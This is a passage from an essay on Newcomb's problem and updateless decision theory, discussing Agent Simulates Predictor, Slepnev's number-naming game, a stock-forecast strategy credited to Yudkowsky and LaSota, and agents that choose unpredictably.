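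The rival in the earlier table behaves just like this agent. It fills the box for copiers and leaves it empty for constant one-boxers. Yet we could work out the rival's best move against every policy without any regress, because the agents in the table respond only to the contents of the box, not to the rival's reasons for filling it. The four completed rules work for the same reason. The Predictor responds to how the agent would respond to the box, and the chain of conditions ends there. It would continue if the agent's choice also depended on how the Predictor responds to policies.

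In the discussion of Yudkowsky's remark, a commenter argued that there is no regress if each agent looks at the other's code, because the code already contains everything the other agent would think about it. The research on programs partly supports this, since a program's text is finite and another program can read all of it. But two programs that run each other to find out what the other does can still go on forever, so they also need a way to stop, such as Oesterheld's method of cooperating outright with some probability, or a limited search for a proof. These methods also help determine which of the consistent outcomes the programs reach.

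The comparison with tit-for-tat partly supports the LessWrong objector. Reacting to what the other side has done is an ordinary way to behave, and a description of the Predictor that doesn't cover it has a real gap. But two players who only copied each other would leave the same gap in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, and specifying their first moves would fill it without any need to call the game ill posed. The comparison is misleading if it suggests that the copier will get the million, because tit-for-tat got cooperation so often by cooperating on the first move, against opponents who had points to lose.

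## Agents that use other facts about the predictor

An agent with enough computing power can simulate the Predictor, work out whether the large box is full, and choose accordingly while the lid is still closed. Closing the lid therefore stops a contrarian only if it has to see inside the box to learn the prediction. An agent can also base its choice on something the Predictor would have to foresee, such as a movement in stock prices, or on something the Predictor cannot work out.

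### Simulating the Predictor

Gary Drescher posed the problem called "agent simulates predictor" in April 2010, distilling it from examples that Wei Dai and others had discussed. The large box is closed. The Predictor understands in general terms how the agent makes decisions and how much computing power the agent has, but doesn't simulate the agent. The agent is updateless and powerful enough to simulate the Predictor completely.

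1. The agent simulates the Predictor and learns whether the large box is full.
2. It treats the answer as a fact that its choice can't change. Two-boxing then pays $1,000 more, so it takes both boxes.
3. The Predictor knows that the agent can do this and will two-box whatever the simulation shows. It therefore leaves the large box empty.
4. The agent's simulation correctly shows an empty box, and the agent leaves with $1,000.

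An agent too weak to carry out the first step would one-box. The Predictor would foresee this, and the weaker agent would get $1,000,000.

This is odd, because updateless agents are supposed to cope with knowing the forecast. Under the both-views rule, they one-box whatever they see in a transparent box. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (cousin_it, 2010) listed the problem as open, and a reader asked why the agent wouldn't do the same here. It doesn't because an updateless agent sets aside only its observations, such as the contents of a transparent box, and the result of a calculation isn't an observation. The agent reaches that result while still working out which policy is best, and from then on treats it as settled. Dai said in the same discussion that such an agent is "not updateless with regard to logical facts". According to cousin_it, the formal versions of the theory also had no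 concept of when to stop thinking.

Vladimir Slepnev, who writes as cousin_it, later restated the problem in terms of proofs. The agent searches for proofs about what each act would pay and takes the act with the highest proven payoff. The Predictor can search only through much shorter proofs, but it has an extra axiom that the agent's proof system is consistent. It reasons that the agent has time to prove that the large box contains some amount X, and therefore that one-boxing pays X and two-boxing pays X + $1,000. The agent would one-box only if it had also proved that one-boxing pays more than X + $1,000. But if it then did one-box, its system would have proved two different payoffs for an act it actually performs, and so would be inconsistent. The Predictor concludes that the agent will two-box.

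The result is different if the agent has the stronger axioms and the Predictor has more time. If the agent knows that whatever the Predictor proves is true, and that the Predictor has time to check every step of the agent's reasoning, then it can prove that the box is full if and only if it one-boxes, without first learning whether the box is full. It proves that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000, so it one-boxes. Knowing how the forecast depends on its choice therefore helps the agent, unlike knowing the forecast itself, which harms it.

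Agents that calculate the forecast can follow the copying or the contrarian policy even when the box is closed, and the unconditional rule fails for them in the same ways as before. The full-box rule is harder to apply to them, because the Predictor can't just show a simulated agent a full box. It would need to know what the agent would do on *calculating* that the box is full. If the Predictor is a fixed program that leaves the box empty, no correct calculation could show that the box is full. The Predictor would then have to tamper with the agent's arithmetic, or find some other way to make sense of asking what the agent would do.

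Vladimir Nesov, who had defended the transparent problem against the copying objection, was not persuaded. He said the Predictor in this story is in effect a rock, because its forecast doesn't depend on the agent's decision, and the story stipulates that it is a two-boxing rock. Drescher granted that there was no dependence in the theory's sense, but questioned whether this was the right sense for making decisions. Thirteen years later, Dai replied that the Predictor is not a rock, because it reaches its forecast by reasoning about the agent, and that the problem was still unsolved.

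Dai's argument is the stronger one in this exchange, since the Predictor would have forecast one-boxing for an agent with a different design. But the Predictor is then responding to how the agent reaches its decision. In *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*, Chris Leong accepts that Newcomb's original Predictor takes account only of what an agent decides. He argues that this defence doesn't apply to Agent Simulates Predictor, because the Predictor can forecast an agent only if the agent's algorithm stays below some limit.

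We can check this with two agents that both one-box whatever they learn. Suppose the Predictor fills the large box only if it establishes that the agent will one-box. The first agent one-boxes after a short argument that the Predictor can follow. The second simulates the Predictor, deliberates for longer than the Predictor can follow, and then one-boxes. They have the same policy, but the first gets $1,000,000 and the second gets nothing. The outcome depends on how the agent computes its policy, so the problem isn't decision-determined, even if we count the whole policy as the decision. Drescher's story alone doesn't reveal this, because the agent that simulates the Predictor there takes both boxes and gets $1,000, like any other two-boxer.

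Nesov later came to prefer a version in which the agent may simulate the Predictor but doesn't have to, and may ignore the result if it does. This makes part of the difference between the two agents a matter of choice. An agent following EDT would pay a great deal to keep a transparent box closed, and here an agent can keep it closed for free by not running the simulation. The agent gets the million only if the Predictor can tell that it won't run the simulation. The change doesn't fully restore decision-determination, because two agents that both decline to simulate may still differ in how easy their reasoning is to follow.

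### The number-naming game

Knowing the other player's move can be a handicap even outside Newcomb's problem. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) describe a game, credited to Slepnev, between a human and an updateless agent that can fully simulate the human. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote, in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing.

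The human doesn't know exactly how the agent works but has heard that it is a very powerful predictor. So the human writes 9, confident that the agent will foresee this. The agent does foresee it and writes 1, which gets it $1, because writing 0 or anything above 1 would get it nothing. Soares and Fallenstein find this result uncomfortable because the player with better foresight gets the worse deal. Slepnev called it "the stupid winner paradox", since two superintelligences could presumably agree on $5 each.

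The human can't safely demand 10, because the agent would then get nothing whatever it wrote and would have no reason to write 0 and let the human collect. Nine is the largest demand that still lets the agent get something.

Being able to predict the human hurts the agent because the human expects it to know the human's number and adjust to it. If the human's number were fixed independently, this ability would do no harm, because the agent could always ignore what it knew. A human who thought the agent had to choose without knowing the human's number would have to worry that it might write 5, in which case demanding 9 would earn nothing. The human's ignorance of the agent's calculations is an advantage for a similar reason, because someone who can't foresee the agent's number can't lower their own demand in response.

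The agent could do better by not always giving way. For example, it could write 5 whenever the human demands more than 5, and otherwise take what is left.

| Agent's policy | A human who knows the policy and responds to it | A human who writes 9 regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Always take what is left | Human gets $9, agent gets $1 | Human gets $9, agent gets $1 |
| Write 5 against any demand above 5 | Each gets $5 | Neither gets anything |

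If p is the probability that the human responds to the policy, the firmer policy is worth 5p dollars to the agent and giving way is worth $1, so the firmer policy is better whenever p is above 20%. But to follow it, the agent must refuse a dollar it already knows it could have, for the sake of what a different human would have done. This is like leaving the $1,000 beside a full box, except that the agent learned what it knows by calculation.

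Nesov again called the weak player a rock, this time with 9 written on it. Against a real rock, no policy can earn more than $1, so earning $1 is not a sign of poor reasoning. Dai replied that the weak player demands 9 because the opponent will simulate whatever it decides and play the best response.

Whether the game is decision-determined depends on which of these players the agent meets. If the human works out how the agent responds to each number, the agent's payoff depends only on its policy. The payoff also depends on the agent's reputation if the human writes 9 against anything reputed to be a powerful predictor. An agent that would have written 5 then gets nothing if its reputation suggests that it gives way. The human in Soares and Fallenstein's story seems to be the second kind of player, having only heard about the agent's powers.

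### Reading the box as a stock forecast

The Predictor is supposed to foresee whatever affects the agent's choice, so an agent can try to use that foresight. In a strategy that Arbital credits to Yudkowsky and Jack LaSota, the boxes are transparent and the agent has until the end of the day to choose. When the agent sees a full box, it resolves to one-box if and only if the S&P 500 stock index ends the day higher. The Predictor put the million in because it expected the agent to one-box on seeing the million, so it must have expected the index to rise. The agent therefore buys options that pay off if the index rises.

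Suppose that the index rises on half of all days, that nothing the agent does affects it, and that the Predictor forecasts this agent correctly 99% of the time under the full-box rule.

| | Index rises | Index falls |
|---|---|---|
| Large box full | 49.5% | 0.5% |
| Large box empty | 0.5% | 49.5% |

An agent that sees a full box can be 99% confident of a rise. If it could bet on the index at even odds, it would gain 98 cents on average for every dollar staked.

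The information isn't free, because the agent now finds a full box only half the time. If it takes both boxes whenever the large one is empty, it averages

0.495 × $1,000,000 + 0.005 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $500,505

from the boxes. The copying policy would have earned $990,010, so the strategy costs $489,505 per game. To make up for this, the agent would have to stake about $500,000 at even odds every time, or about $1,000,000 if it bets only when the box is full. Arbital remarks that a reliable forecast of something like this could easily be worth more than a million dollars. For a small investor, plain one-boxing is the better plan.

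The agent must also carry out its resolution. At the end of a day on which the index has risen, it will see a million dollars in one box and a thousand in the other, and it must leave the thousand. An agent following CDT or EDT would take both boxes at that point unless it had bound itself. The Predictor would foresee this and leave the large box empty, whatever the index was going to do. If an agent instead one-boxed even after a fall, the large box would always be full. In both cases, the contents would be unrelated to share prices.

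An empty box is harder to interpret than a full one. Under the full-box rule, an empty box shows only that the Predictor expected the agent to two-box if the box had been full. The agent may infer that the index would have fallen in that case, but it wants to know whether the index will fall now. Arbital therefore allows the agent to bet on a fall only under two conditions.

One assumption is that the agent would have made the same resolution if the box had been full. The Predictor never considered what the agent would do on seeing an empty box, so what the agent resolves then is irrelevant. If the agent would have bet on the price of gold on seeing a full box, or just taken both boxes, the empty box isn't evidence about the S&P 500.

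The other condition is that the index moves independently of the options that the agent buys. Arbital states this without exceptions, but the trick still works if buying options on a rise pushes the index up a little and buying options on a fall pushes it down. If the index would have fallen even after a bet on a rise, it will certainly fall after a bet on a fall. The trick fails if the trades have less predictable effects, for example because other investors notice them and react. The index might then fall on a given day if the agent bets on a rise, but rise that day if it bets on a fall.

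These complications come from the full-box rule. If the Predictor could follow the unconditional rule for this agent, an empty box would mean that the agent will in fact two-box, and so that the index will fall. Under the empty-box rule, the full box, rather than the empty one, needs the extra assumptions.

The strategy also assumes that the Predictor can foresee everything that moves share prices before the end of the day, not just how one agent reasons. The couple of dozen successes that Arbital mentions would be good evidence of this skill only if some of the players had tied their choices to something equally hard to foresee. If the Predictor is right about the index only 55% of the time, the agent's average gain drops from 98 cents to 10 cents per dollar staked. If the Predictor leaves the box empty for everyone who tries this, the agent learns nothing about share prices from an empty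 box.

The problem is still decision-determined if the policy counts as the decision. The agent now responds to both the box and the index, so a policy must cover four combinations instead of two. Agents with the same policy face the same prospects, however they arrived at it. The movement of the index plays the same part as a coin toss and isn't a further fact about the agent.

### Choices that the Predictor can't work out

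In some games an agent does better if it is unpredictable. A commenter on *Extensive-form games as a model of UDT* imagines a predictor that simulates the agent and then puts a dollar in whichever of two boxes it expects the agent not to pick. A deterministic agent never gets the dollar, but one with an outside source of randomness, such as radioactive decay, can get it half the time. An agent without such a source may still be able to hide its choice. *More on predicting agents* points out that it can use its computing power to produce random-looking numbers that would take other agents too much computation to reproduce.

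The same methods work against Newcomb's Predictor, and they suggest an objection to the whole story. If an agent uses an atom to choose between one-boxing and two-boxing with equal probability, no forecast of its act can be right more than half the time, whether or not the agent sees the forecast. So the Predictor seemingly must either lose its excellent record or refuse to play with such agents.

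A natural reply is that the stated accuracy covers only the agents that the Predictor can predict. This is reasonable if the accuracy is an average over many players. If the Predictor is right about everyone else, a 99% record is compatible with 2% of players choosing by a fair coin. The reply also fits Arbital's Predictor, whose record covers only players who saw a full box. But if the Predictor in the story can never be wrong about anyone's act, the objection succeeds, and the story has to exclude people who choose at random.

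If the Predictor is claimed to be accurate only for some agents, the problem still has to specify what it does with the rest. If it leaves the large box empty for them, as Nozick's does for coin-flippers, an agent that flips a fair coin averages $500. If it fills the box, the same agent averages $1,000,500, more than a constant one-boxer gets. An agent could do even better by running a calculation too long for the Predictor to follow and then taking both boxes, which would earn it $1,001,000 every time. To keep rewarding one-boxing, the Predictor therefore generally needs to leave the box empty for agents it can't predict, which gives agents a reason to make themselves easy to predict.

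Physical randomness and long calculations can both leave the Predictor able only to guess, but they differ in whether the problem remains decision-determined. A policy can include probabilities, such as a 50% chance of one-boxing on seeing a full box. Two agents that choose at random with the same probabilities then have the same policy, so any rule that uses only these probabilities gives them the same prospects, even if it leaves the box empty for both. The problem is therefore still decision-determined if policies count as decisions.

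Agents with the same policy can fare differently if one of them relies on a long calculation. Say an agent works through a long chain of arithmetic with no known short cut, and one-boxes if the last digit is even. If the last digit is in fact even, this agent one-boxes whatever it sees, so it has the same policy as a constant one-boxer. But the Predictor can't finish the arithmetic, so it leaves the large box empty and the agent gets nothing, while an ordinary constant one-boxer gets the million. The two agents differ in how they compute the policy, as do the two one-boxers in the simulation problem.

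Saving the definition by counting the agent's whole algorithm as its decision would make the term "decision-determined" useless, because even the superintelligence that demands choices in alphabetical order would then pose a decision-determined problem.

A time limit is a better remedy. If the agent has to choose within a certain number of computing steps, and the Predictor has many more, the Predictor can simulate any deterministic agent to the end, while the agent no longer has time to run a full simulation of the Predictor. Excluding these agents is easier than excluding contrarians, because it requires only a time limit. The Predictor still can't foresee whether an atom will decay, but it has time to work out how the agent would respond to either result, and so how likely the agent is to one-box.
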